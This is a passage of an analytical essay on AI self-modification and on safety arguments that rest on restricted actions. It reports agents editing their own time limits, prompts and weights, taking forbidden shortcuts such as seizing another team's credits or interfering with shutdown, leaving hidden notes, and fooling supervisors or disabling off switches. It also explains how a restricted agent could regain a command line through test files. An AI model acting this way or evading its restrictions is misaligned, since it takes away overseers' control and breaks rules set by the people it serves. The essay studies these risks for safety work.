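The published results measure what models could do when a system prompt told them to look for limitations and roadblocks, consider alternatives to solving the task directly, and never give up. This prompt raised performance by 5% to 20%, depending on the task. It didn't mention changing settings, but it made the agent far more likely to look for whatever was limiting it than an instruction like "Keep this working" would.

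#### Self-modification without visible reasoning

Fronsdal and Lindner also had a weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, read what Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote during the self-modification tasks and judge whether Sonnet was reasoning about changing itself. They checked the judgements against 810 records they had labelled by hand. With a suitable threshold, Haiku missed 1.7% of the cases and raised a false alarm in 3%.

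When Sonnet had to act immediately, without writing any reasoning, it still kept between 40% and 60% of its original performance. It even did better on the long-file task. This may be because shorter messages left room for more actions, or because acting without reasoning made its behaviour more varied and led to some lucky successes. The paper also attributes the few successes in the monitored version of this task to luck.

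This makes it harder to tell what Irregular's agent knew. An agent's written reasoning can show that it understood a change. But if the reasoning never mentions the agent itself, the agent may have made the change by accident, out of habit, or knowingly without writing that down.

*MISR* describes models from 2024, so its results don't show what current agents can do. Irregular found that capable models propose retraining without a hint, but this doesn't prove progress on the same ability, because the faulty component in Irregular's test belonged to the application the agent had to repair. In *MISR*, the agent had to work out that the obstacle was one of its own settings.

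### Launch scripts and persona files

The AI Scientist, a system for automated research that Chris Lu and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an early example from outside such tests. Fronsdal and Lindner cite it as evidence that agents sometimes try to modify and improve their own launch script, the code that starts and controls a run. In one edit, the system changed its own time limit.

Extending the time limit lets an unfinished experiment finish. To make this change, the system had to recognise which number was stopping the program, but it didn't need any wider understanding of itself. The limit is part of the scaffold, like the line that controls how many attempts the coding agent makes. Changing it comes closer to breaking a rule than the kelp repair does, since people set a time limit to stop a program even if it hasn't finished. An instruction that doesn't mention the limit can hardly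 count as permission to remove it.

A persona file is much easier to change. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, keeps its persona description in a text file it can edit. Editing that file is self-modification at the level of the prompt. But if the design invites the agent to keep the file up to date, the agent hasn't discovered self-modification on its own. The user may also have asked for a different tone shortly before the edit. To establish that an edit was unprompted, one would need both the earlier conversation and a file history that shows who changed each line.

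### When agents break rules to finish a task

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) uses a larger experiment to look more closely at when agents take steps that nobody authorised. It tested ten models on seven tasks under eight conditions, with three runs of each combination, or 1,680 in total. Every task had an approved procedure and a shortcut. The prompt didn't point out the shortcut, and the agent had to find both routes in the files and tools.

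The tasks and their shortcuts were:

- passing a financial audit, by transferring tokens into a restricted reserve;
- covering a budget shortfall, by taking credits from another team;
- submitting a computing job on time, by using somebody else's more privileged account;
- continuing a software update, by overriding maintenance controls;
- saving the results of a training run, by tampering with the controls that were about to end it;
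- finishing an analysis on a machine due for removal, by interfering with its shutdown or faking the submission;
- resolving support tickets, by leaving hidden notes for future sessions.

Only the last of these is clearly self-modification, since stored notes can change how the agent behaves later. Interfering with the machine's removal would let the agent work longer but wouldn't change its policy. The training run belongs to another model. The other four shortcuts change money, accounts or controls rather than the agent itself, just as the models in Palisade's study changed a chess game.

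Agents took a shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 runs (5.1%). Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of the 86. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none in 168 runs each. If the runs were independent, either model's true rate on tasks like these could still be as high as about 1.8%, which could mean many shortcuts in a system that runs thousands of tasks a day.

The budget, software-update and machine-removal tasks together produced 73 of the cases, leaving 13 for the other four tasks. Agents therefore left hidden notes, or did something the researchers counted as equivalent, in at most 13 of the 240 runs of the support task. In one of those runs, Kimi K2.6 stopped a support program so that the approved tool for passing on notes fell back to working locally. Clear self-modification was therefore uncommon in this experiment, although the experiment offered only one form of it.

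The conditions made a large difference. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report the counts for two of them and the differences between most of the rest, from which the other counts follow:

| Condition | Runs with a shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved procedure works | 4 |
| The same, but somebody is watching | 6 |
| The policy on the shortcut is vague | 14 |
| Forbidden, and success is critical | 4 |
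| Forbidden, critical, with an existential framing | 3 |
| Permitted and useful | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | 1 |
| Forbidden, and the approved procedure is blocked | 37 |

Telling agents that success was critical made no difference, but blocking the approved procedure raised the number of shortcuts from 4 to 37. Even then, agents took the shortcut in fewer than one in five runs. In one blocked version of the budget task, GPT-5.5 reported that it was still 500 credits short and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1, a model from Z.ai, took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department could sort out the transfer later.

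The researchers then repeated the blocked condition with the two Gemini models on the three tasks that had produced the most cases. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Three changes each reduced this to 4 of 18: a reminder to report obstacles, a clearer statement of the rule in the prompt, and an obstacle-reporting tool whose use counted as completing the task. The samples are small, but the results suggest that an agent is less likely to break a rule if it has an acceptable way to stop.

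By analogy, the coding agent would be most likely to change its own scaffold when ordinary repairs had failed and it had no acceptable way to report this. The analogy may not hold, because an agent may treat its own files more or less cautiously than another team's credits.

### The cases sorted

Together with the systems that researchers built to rewrite themselves, the cases look like this:

| Case | The agent's instructions | Layer |
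|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Change instructed | Scaffold |
| Stroganov's models | Change instructed | Prompt |
| Fan and colleagues' model | Change instructed | Weights |
| *MISR*, when the prompt describes the change | Change instructed | Scaffold settings |
| *MISR*, hardest versions | Change unmentioned; no model passed | Scaffold settings |
| OpenClaw's persona file | Permitted, if the design invites edits | Prompt |
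| AI Scientist's time limit | Change unmentioned, though the limit implies a rule | Scaffold |
| Irregular's coding agent | Change unmentioned | Weights |
| *Instrumental Choices*, hidden notes | Forbidden, vague or permitted, depending on the condition | Memory |

The deepest unprompted change was to the weights in Irregular's test. It required the least self-knowledge because the model was also part of the application. No agent in the table set out to replace its final goal. This would be expected if the argument for goal preservation is right, but the tasks don't really test that argument because they gave agents hardly any reason to want a different goal.

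### Competing explanations

If an agent works out a change as a strategy, its choice should depend on what the change achieves, as it did with the shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*. When the agents had permission, they took the shortcut in 17 runs if it was useful and in only one if it wasn't. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had other models examine the records of the 86 cases, and in 83 the records supported the view that the agent took the shortcut for the sake of the task. In 78 of the 83, the agent's text connected the shortcut to its task, and in 74 the agent had tried the approved procedure first. The researchers found no direct evidence of coherent planning against the user.

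Agents therefore seem able to choose unauthorised means because those means are useful, which is all that an instrumental strategy requires. Only the support task bears on whether an agent also sees itself as something it can change.

Ordinary bug-fixing is a simpler explanation for what Irregular's agent did than a strategy of self-modification. The agent had a faulty application, traced the fault to a component and repaired it. The same description fits the AI Scientist if the time limit counts as the fault. The consequences are no smaller if an agent is only fixing a bug, since the next session runs on the new weights whatever the agent intended. But an agent that was only fixing bugs would leave its weights alone if the fault lay elsewhere, whereas one that understood the general value of self-improvement might modify them again during unrelated tasks.

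An agent might also retrain a model because it has read about many engineers who did. Fine-tuning is a standard remedy for a model that lacks specialised knowledge, and a language model has presumably seen it recommended very often. This is compatible with the other explanations, since an agent can learn from text that fine-tuning works and then use it where it helps, as a human engineer would. Pure imitation, in which the agent repeats a familiar sequence of steps whether or not they help, is a weaker explanation for the difference between 17 shortcuts and one. But it can't be ruled out for Irregular's test, because an agent that copied good engineering practice would also prefer a simple fix to the application if it saw one.

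Finally, the experimental setup clearly contributed to the behaviour. Irregular gave the agent access to the weights, the training software and the means of deployment, and found that the tools and weights made proposals to retrain more likely. But companies that host their own models may well give a maintenance agent similar access, in which case this influence is part of real use and not a flaw in the experiment. How many companies do so is unknown.

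Ambiguous instructions are a more serious concern. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues point out that earlier studies reported frequent resistance to shutdown, but that a follow-up by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda found that ambiguous instructions could explain much of it. Irregular's prompt was also ambiguous. It asked the agent to make sure the application handled the queries, which an agent could reasonably take as permission to change any part of the application, including its model. Irregular acknowledges that an instruction to fix a failing system can leave unclear what the agent is allowed to change.

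A loose instruction and an ordinary repair are enough to explain what the agent did in the test. The retraining is still unprompted self-modification, because neither the task nor the design called for new weights, but it is weak evidence that the agent chose to modify itself. The evidence would be much stronger if an agent knew it ran on the model, had been told to leave the model unchanged, and retrained it anyway.

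## Safety arguments that rest on restricted actions

Irregular's agent could retrain the model it ran on because it had a way to deploy the result. An obvious precaution is to leave an agent no such channel, and the safety argument built on this idea is short:

1. The system can output only items from a fixed set.
2. No sequence of these items changes the system's prompt, memory, scaffold, weights or goal.
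3. So the system cannot modify itself.

The argument is attractive mainly because its conclusion follows from two premises that are not about the system's goals or intelligence. Nobody can yet read a model's goals from its weights, but an engineer can usually find out where its outputs go.

### A Go program, a chatbot and a coding agent

For AlphaZero playing Go, both premises are nearly true. It has 362 possible outputs, one for each point on the board and one for passing. Its code rules out illegal moves, and a move changes only the board. The exceptions are minor. Its games become training data, and its search uses memory that other programs may need. A programmer can check all this by reading the code, since a move has an effect in only a few parts of it.

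A chatbot outputs text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it has $10^{2500}$ possible replies of 500 tokens. This set is fixed, but it contains instructions for nearly everything, including changes to the chatbot. The argument therefore depends on what happens to the text. Displaying it on a screen doesn't change the chatbot, but saving notes from each conversation does, and so does training the next version on the conversations. A user might also run code that the chatbot wrote.

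The coding agent also outputs only text, and if it uses the same model as the chatbot, it can produce exactly the same outputs. But the agent's scaffold passes some of that text to a command line, which executes it. The premise about a fixed set is true of every digital system, including dangerous ones, so it doesn't establish safety by itself. The argument also needs the claim that no sequence of outputs changes the system, which is false for the coding agent if its commands can modify its own prompt or scaffold.

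### How outputs can still reach the system

A list of permitted outputs normally describes the intended effect of each output and leaves out its side effects. The neural network that crashed its tic-tac-toe opponents did so just by naming squares, which the rules allowed. A developer who wants to defend the claim about sequences therefore has to consider effects on memory, running time and log files as well as the intended effects. Suppose every reply from a chatbot is logged, and a nightly job fine-tunes the chatbot on that log. Its replies then change its weights, although none of them contains a command. If the chatbot had information about the job, it could choose its replies for their effect on its next version.

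A restricted system can also affect the world through people who act on its outputs. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern, gives the example of Google Maps, which only displays directions but changes traffic because so many drivers follow them. Similarly, a chatbot might respond to a complaint about misread dates by suggesting a new line for its own system prompt. If the developer considers the suggestion before adopting it, the decision is arguably the developer's. But a developer who pastes in every suggestion unread is in effect letting the chatbot edit its own prompt. Gwern expects users to check a system's answers less as they come to trust it.

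General-purpose tools cause the most trouble, because the premise is about sequences of outputs, not single ones. Suppose the company takes away the coding agent's command line and lets it only edit files in the application's folder, run the application's tests, and restart the server. None of these operations is meant to touch the agent's scaffold. But tests are programs, and they are stored in the folder that the agent may edit. The agent can therefore regain the equivalent of a command line by writing a "test" that changes any file the test runner has permission to change, and then running it.

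A developer can't rule this out by trying every sequence. Even ignoring what the agent writes in each edit, there are $3^{10}$, or 59,049, possible sequences of ten operations. No general method can decide, for every possible program, whether running it will ever change a given file. Operators normally use permissions instead. They store the agent's scaffold under another account or on another machine, and the operating system blocks the change whatever program attempts it. The premise then becomes a claim that this boundary is secure, which is much easier to defend but can still be false. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents had left their test environments in July.

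Even if a boundary is secure, an agent can still find a substitute for the forbidden change. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* gives the example of the calculator, which people built because they can't rewrite the part of the brain that does arithmetic. A coding agent with a read-only prompt could write a log-reading script, save it with the application's files and keep using it. Since stored notes and tools count as self-modification, the premise that an agent can't modify itself is strictly true only of agents that can save nothing. A company that wants its agent to save files has to defend a narrower claim, for example that the agent can't change its weights or its scaffold.

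### What a restriction does to a learner

A learning agent may adapt to a restriction. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt study this with an extension of the standard model of reinforcement learning, which consists of states, actions, a rule for what happens next, rewards and a discount factor. They add a function

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

which gives the probability that action $a$ takes place in state $s$ if the agent's policy is $\pi$. Without any interference this equals $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability with which the agent picks the action. A list of permitted actions corresponds to

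$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s) = \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid s) / Z & \text{if } a \text{ is permitted in } s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $Z$ scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. AlphaZero treats illegal moves in the same way. The function can also represent a supervisor who overrides the agent, random exploration, or damage to a robot's motors. Because it takes the whole policy as an input, it can even represent a supervisor who inspects the agent's neural network and lets it proceed only if satisfied.

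Suppose an agent has to choose between two machines for a job. On the monitored machine, the proper procedure earns 6 points and a shortcut earns 10. However, a filter catches nine out of ten attempts at the shortcut and makes the agent stop instead, which earns nothing. On the unmonitored machine, the agent can earn 5 points. The job ends after one action on either machine. Four learning methods would settle on the following behaviour:

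| Method | Estimate for the monitored machine | Choice | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | Monitored machine, shortcut | 1 |
| Virtual Sarsa | 10 | Monitored machine, shortcut | 1 |
| Empirical Sarsa | 1 | Unmonitored machine | 5 |
| Direct reward maximisation | 6 | Monitored machine, proper procedure | 6 |

The first three methods credit each reward to the action that took place, not the one the agent picked. When the filter turns a shortcut into a stop, the agent records the reward of 0 as the result of stopping. Its estimate for the shortcut comes only from the attempts that got through, so that estimate stays at 10. On the monitored machine, an agent using any of the three methods would try the shortcut every time.

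The four algorithms differ in how they value going to the machine. Q-learning assumes the best available action will follow, as it did with the whisky. Virtual Sarsa samples the next action from the agent's own policy, which favours the shortcut, and arrives at the same value. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually follows, usually a stop, so it learns to avoid the machine. Direct reward maximisation ignores individual steps. It tries out whole policies and keeps the one with the highest total reward, which is to follow the procedure.

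Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best if there were no interference. The result requires every action to take place infinitely often in every state. If the filter in the example never let a shortcut through, the agent's estimate for it would stay at its initial value.

Two incentives can lead a learner to work around a restriction. It may move to a state where the restriction has less effect, as empirical Sarsa does, or it may adjust its policy so that the restriction isn't triggered. Langlois and Everitt call both "adversarial", but adjusting the policy can mean just following the rule, as in the example, or deceiving whoever enforces it.

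#### An overseer that an agent can fool

Their main experiment gave the agent a choice between doing a task in a simulation and doing it for real, with a 10% chance of getting the option it didn't choose. Completing the task earned 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the scoring earned 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Whenever the agent was about to do the real task, a supervisor tested its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task, which lost the agent 3 points.

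Each method produced the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose the real task, tried to exploit the flaw in both places and got caught, which works out at an average of −2.6 points. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation, where nobody punished the exploit, and averaged 0.6. An evolutionary method, which maximises reward directly, completed the task properly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. It averaged 2.7, compared with 1.8 for an honest agent that always chose the real task and completed it.

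Langlois and Everitt consider the two lowest-scoring methods arguably the best, because their failures make the flaw in the scoring obvious. But ignoring interference, as these methods do, can also be harmful. In versions of the gridworlds by Leike and colleagues, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left an off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolutionary method avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch, because a learner that takes interference into account protects itself from both damage and its supervisors.

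Designers have some control over whether a learner adapts to interference with its actions. If the learner records the action it picked rather than the one that took place, the interference becomes part of its environment, and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. A designer could therefore keep the learner from adapting to the off switch while still letting it learn about the whisky. This doesn't work if the interference depends on the whole policy, as with the supervisor who runs a simulation.

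These results also show that the behaviour depends on whether an algorithm's estimates use the actions that the agent picks or those that take place. Leike and colleagues suspected that it depends on whether the algorithm learns about the policy it is currently following, but Virtual Sarsa does so and still behaves like Q-learning.

The experiments used tiny worlds and, except for the evolutionary method, algorithms that store a separate estimate for each action in each state. They don't show which row of the table a language-model agent belongs in. An agent that plans using a world model that includes the filter would presumably act like the reward maximiser, and could be obedient or deceptive depending on how easy the filter is to fool. Langlois and Everitt mention earlier work by William Saunders and colleagues in which a more complex agent learned to defeat a filter on its actions.

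### Blocking the change or removing the reason for it

A restriction is safer if the agent has no reason to get around it. Arbital's *Averting the convergent instrumental strategy of self-improvement* argues that advanced agents will by default have a strong incentive to improve themselves, so they will look for ways to defeat any simple block. If the block is the only safeguard, safety depends on the agent failing at something it is trying to do. The entry concludes that anyone who wants to limit an agent's capabilities should find a way to remove the incentive, but it doesn't offer one.

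An agent that doesn't try to defeat a block can still have an incentive to take the action it blocks. The Q-learning agent never tries to bypass the filter, but it keeps attempting the shortcut, so the filter has to work every time. An agent with no incentive to take the shortcut wouldn't attempt it even if the filter broke.

The "default" is also disputable, because an agent that followed Salib's reasoning would avoid large self-modifications on its own. The designer would then need a block only for small changes and for agents that don't recognise the danger.

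Arbital's calculator example comes from a discussion of agents that are built entirely from algorithms people understand and that don't modify themselves extensively. Such an agent might get its ability from a very large computer instead of from improving itself, and people would monitor what it was working on. According to Arbital, this is expected to simplify many safety problems. But nobody knows how much capability its developers would give up, or whether they could stay ahead of less careful competitors. Intending to build such an agent also doesn't guarantee getting one, because the more the agent's way of thinking differs from how it would prefer to think, the more likely it is to find the equivalent of a calculator.

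A commenter on the entry sees no meaningful difference between self-modification and AI systems helping to design AI systems, which already happens. The commenter argues that if developers can control this year's systems, using them to help design next year's adds no special difficulty, and if developers can't, they have already lost. The reply was that the danger comes from changes so deep that existing monitoring methods no longer work. Training a network could count as self-improvement, but people still understand the algorithm afterwards.

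That reply is convincing about monitoring, and it suggests that banning changes people can't inspect would be more useful than banning all self-modification. But the commenter's point still matters for the basic argument, because an agent that can't change itself but can design its own replacement would satisfy the argument's conclusion without making anyone safer.

### A sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, combine a restriction with a way to remove the incentive. Their agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives a reward between 0 and 1. No information leaves the room while the door is closed. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent gets 0 for any remaining steps. The agent is myopic, meaning it cares only about its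 reward in the current episode.

In this design, the agent can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves. By then it has received all the reward it cares about, so no effect on the outside world can help it. The design thus addresses the problem of people acting on the agent's outputs, without trying to stop them. The operator may follow the agent's advice after leaving, but the agent has no reason to shape that advice to influence the outside world.

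The agent still has to learn this. It considers many possible models of the world and uses the most probable one to choose its actions. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, and the agent calls on the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. With probability 1, the agent eventually earns at least about as much reward per episode as the mentor would.

A model can predict every reward correctly and still be dangerous. The operator types a reward, and the computer stores it in memory. The beliefs "my reward is what the operator types" and "my reward is what the memory contains" lead to the same predictions as long as nobody tampers with the memory. An agent that holds the second belief might try to trick the operator into starting something outside the room that later alters the memory.

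To discourage such beliefs, Cohen and colleagues limit how much memory a model may use for its predictions during an episode. A model with a limit of $\ell$ memory cells gets an initial probability proportional to $\beta^\ell$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. If $\beta$ is 0.5, a model that needs 20 more cells than another starts out about a million times less probable, other things being equal. A model that leaves the outside world frozen until the episode ends should need fewer cells than one that keeps track of it.

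They call a model benign if the rewards it predicts don't depend on effects that the agent's actions in that episode have outside the room. Their safety theorem is

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\left[\text{from some episode on, the agent always uses a benign model}\right] = 1$$

A designer can therefore bring this probability as close to 1 as desired by choosing a small enough $\beta$. In the proof, the agent's model eventually becomes accurate, and with a small $\beta$ the agent will probably stop using models that need more memory than the true one. Every accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than that, so only benign models are left.

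That last claim is an assumption. As indirect support, Cohen and colleagues report that among the better-performing programs on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory. They call this a proof of concept. The agent must also start with the true model among its candidates, which in practice means considering something like every computable world. No real computer could run such an agent, but they hope the design will carry over to practical systems.

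The theorem holds only in the long run and doesn't specify the episode after which the agent is safe. It also covers only power outside the room. If the agent could increase its reward by persuading the operator to change the computer during the episode, its myopia would not deter it. The proof assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. The design therefore removes the agent's reason to affect the outside world, but relies on hardware, software and the operator to prevent self-modification inside the room.

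The agent also has a reason to be convincing, whether or not it is correct. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because operators can learn from mistakes. For example, operators could use another episode to ask for the best argument against an earlier proposal. That seems reasonable for research questions, where people can take their time. The coding agent couldn't work this way, because a web application needs repairs while it is connected to the world.

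### Bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes a less drastic restriction. He expects AI to develop as a collection of services that each carry out limited tasks, such as translating a text or designing a part. Creating new services would itself be a service. A system that provides one service doesn't have to improve itself, because developers can collect data from many copies, build a better version centrally, test it and replace the old one. He considers this more practical than self-modification, because a single agent learns only from its own experience.

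A task needs limits on time and resources, as well as a narrow subject, to weaken an agent's incentive to modify itself. Drexler recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that even a narrow goal, such as playing the best possible game of chess, can lead to the enormous sub-goal of turning everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. Google's translation system, by contrast, has no goal beyond translating the current sentence, and a plan to become a better translator next year would not serve that goal.

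The break-even example supports this, since the agent had to complete many tasks before the change to the scaffold saved more resources than it had taken to make. If the company replaced "Keep this working" with separate jobs, each with a deadline and a limit on computing time, most improvements would take more resources than they saved.

Drexler adds that optimising a system for one task limits what else it can do, just as tuning a car for the race track makes it useless as a bus. If training penalises heavy use of computation, it tends to remove abilities that the task doesn't need. Developers can also limit a system by controlling the information it receives, since it can't perform a task that requires information it doesn't have.

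Irregular's test shows that a bounded task can still lead to self-modification. The agent only had to repair one application, but it retrained the model because that seemed to be the way to finish the job. The change served the current task, so a short horizon wouldn't have prevented it. A control at the boundary, such as denying the agent write access to the weights, would have.

Drexler doesn't claim that his approach guarantees safety. He gives the example of a learning system that has read and write access to the internet and the goal of maximising the money in certain accounts. Such a system might crash a power grid to profit from falling share prices. People can build it from the same components, even when safer designs are available.

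### Why developers give systems more actions

Gwern's essay argues that users will prefer agents to "tool AIs", which only provide information and leave it to people to act, partly because waiting for people limits speed. If a person accounts for a share $f$ of the time a process takes, speeding up the machine can make the whole process at most $1/f$ times as fast. If the coding agent needs ten minutes for a repair and a developer needs another ten to check it, an infinitely fast agent would only halve the total. The company therefore gains more from removing the check as the agent gets better.

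People may also stop adding anything useful to an AI's decisions. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the people mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, according to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People also generally want results rather than advice, just as a driver who asks for directions would rather already be at the destination.

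The essay also claims that being able to act makes a system more intelligent. A system can learn faster if it chooses which data to learn from, and it can save computation by deciding how long to think about each question. The essay's examples also include choosing the learning rate, other training settings and the design of the network. An agent that makes these choices for its own network is modifying itself, so the pressure to give systems more actions includes pressure to let them change their own parts.

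The essay argues that agents can't be worse than tools because an agent could always choose not to act. This holds only if the agent knows when not to act. In the whisky gridworld, the Q-learning agent would have scored higher if it had been unable to drink. The essay therefore assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

The economic half of the argument has held up better than the half about intelligence. Language models acquired much of their knowledge by predicting fixed collections of text that they didn't choose. But developers then connected them to tools because this made them more useful. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, likewise says that AI companies try to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

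Drexler could accept all this and reply that a service can act without having a goal that extends beyond its task. The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest, since Gwern is mainly concerned with whether a system acts and Drexler with how far its goals extend. But a user who is tired of starting the same repair job every night will want an agent that keeps the application working. The demand for convenience therefore favors longer tasks as well as more actions.

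### Inability arguments in safety cases

If restrictions change whenever a developer adds a tool, someone has to keep checking whether the safety argument still holds. Other industries use a safety case for this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), following a standard source, defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Britain's nuclear industry introduced the formal version in 1965. Developers start a safety case when they begin building the system and maintain it until they retire the system.

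Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapt the method to AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. They distinguish four kinds of argument:

- **Inability:** the system couldn't cause the harm in any realistic setting.
- **Control:** it couldn't cause the harm given the measures that restrain it.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could cause the harm but reliably won't.
- **Deference:** AI advisers that are at least as credible as human experts judge it safe.

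The argument from restricted actions is usually a control argument, even though people state it as "the system can't". One can test this by imagining the system without the restriction. AlphaZero almost certainly couldn't use a command line if it had one, so its inability is real. The coding agent could edit its scaffold as soon as someone gave it access, so if it can't do so today, that is because of file permissions.

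An inability argument needs support for six claims, according to Clymer and colleagues:

1. A red team, whose members play the part of attackers, has identified ways in which users or an unrestricted system could cause the harm.
2. The team has designed substitute tasks, and a system that fails them couldn't carry out those strategies either.
3. The system fails the tasks even after developers fine-tune it to do them.
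4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the relevant abilities if the system has them.
5. The system will remain incapable while it learns or changes during deployment.
6. The red team is good enough at finding strategies compared with users and the system itself.

For self-modification, the strategies would include editing a prompt file, retraining the model and persuading a developer to make the change. Fronsdal and Lindner's *MISR* tests could serve as substitute tasks for editing a prompt file. Failing them without fine-tuning wouldn't be enough to show that a model lacks the ability, because it may have an ability that it doesn't show when simply asked.

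Because of the fifth claim, self-modification matters to inability arguments about every other danger. If a developer shows that a coding agent can't break into a bank, and the agent then improves its scaffold, the result may no longer hold. A test of the Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent, for example, would have been little evidence of what its best agent could do. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer might argue that scaffold improvements will be small, or monitor them and reassess the system. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results make it hard to assume that such improvements will be small, at least on programming tasks.

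A developer who relies on inability therefore has to either show that the agent can't change itself much or retest it after each change. Freezing the weights isn't enough if the agent can edit its prompt or store new tools.

#### From inability to control

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would probably rely on inability, because methods for testing dangerous capabilities were relatively well established. Once systems crossed the thresholds that such tests look for, developers would need other kinds of argument, which had no established methods or record of real-world use, and the stakes would be higher. Clymer and colleagues also expected inability arguments to come first, followed by arguments from control, trustworthiness and finally deference.

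Evidence from 2025 and 2026 rules out a general claim that AI agents can't modify themselves. Agents have changed their own prompts, scaffolds and weights, and in Irregular's test they did so without anyone suggesting it. A developer could still claim that a particular small model can't do these things. For a capable coding agent with access to its own files, the developer's realistic options are to restrict it or to show that it can be trusted.

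In a control argument, the red team assumes the agent will use its best strategy for getting around the restrictions, then tries to show that even this would fail. This is a sensible response to Arbital's warning because it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, but it doesn't remove the incentive described in the warning. Clymer and colleagues rate such arguments as potentially strong because the red team knows the countermeasures and can try many attacks, while the agent may get few chances. They are less confident about systems that could invent plans no human tester would think of.

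The argument also has to hold for as long as the system is in use. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors keep checking a safety case and revoke approval if new evidence undermines it. For the coding agent, even one new tool could be such evidence. If the company later lets the agent run tests to check its own repairs, the company needs a new argument that no sequence of the agent's outputs can change its scaffold.
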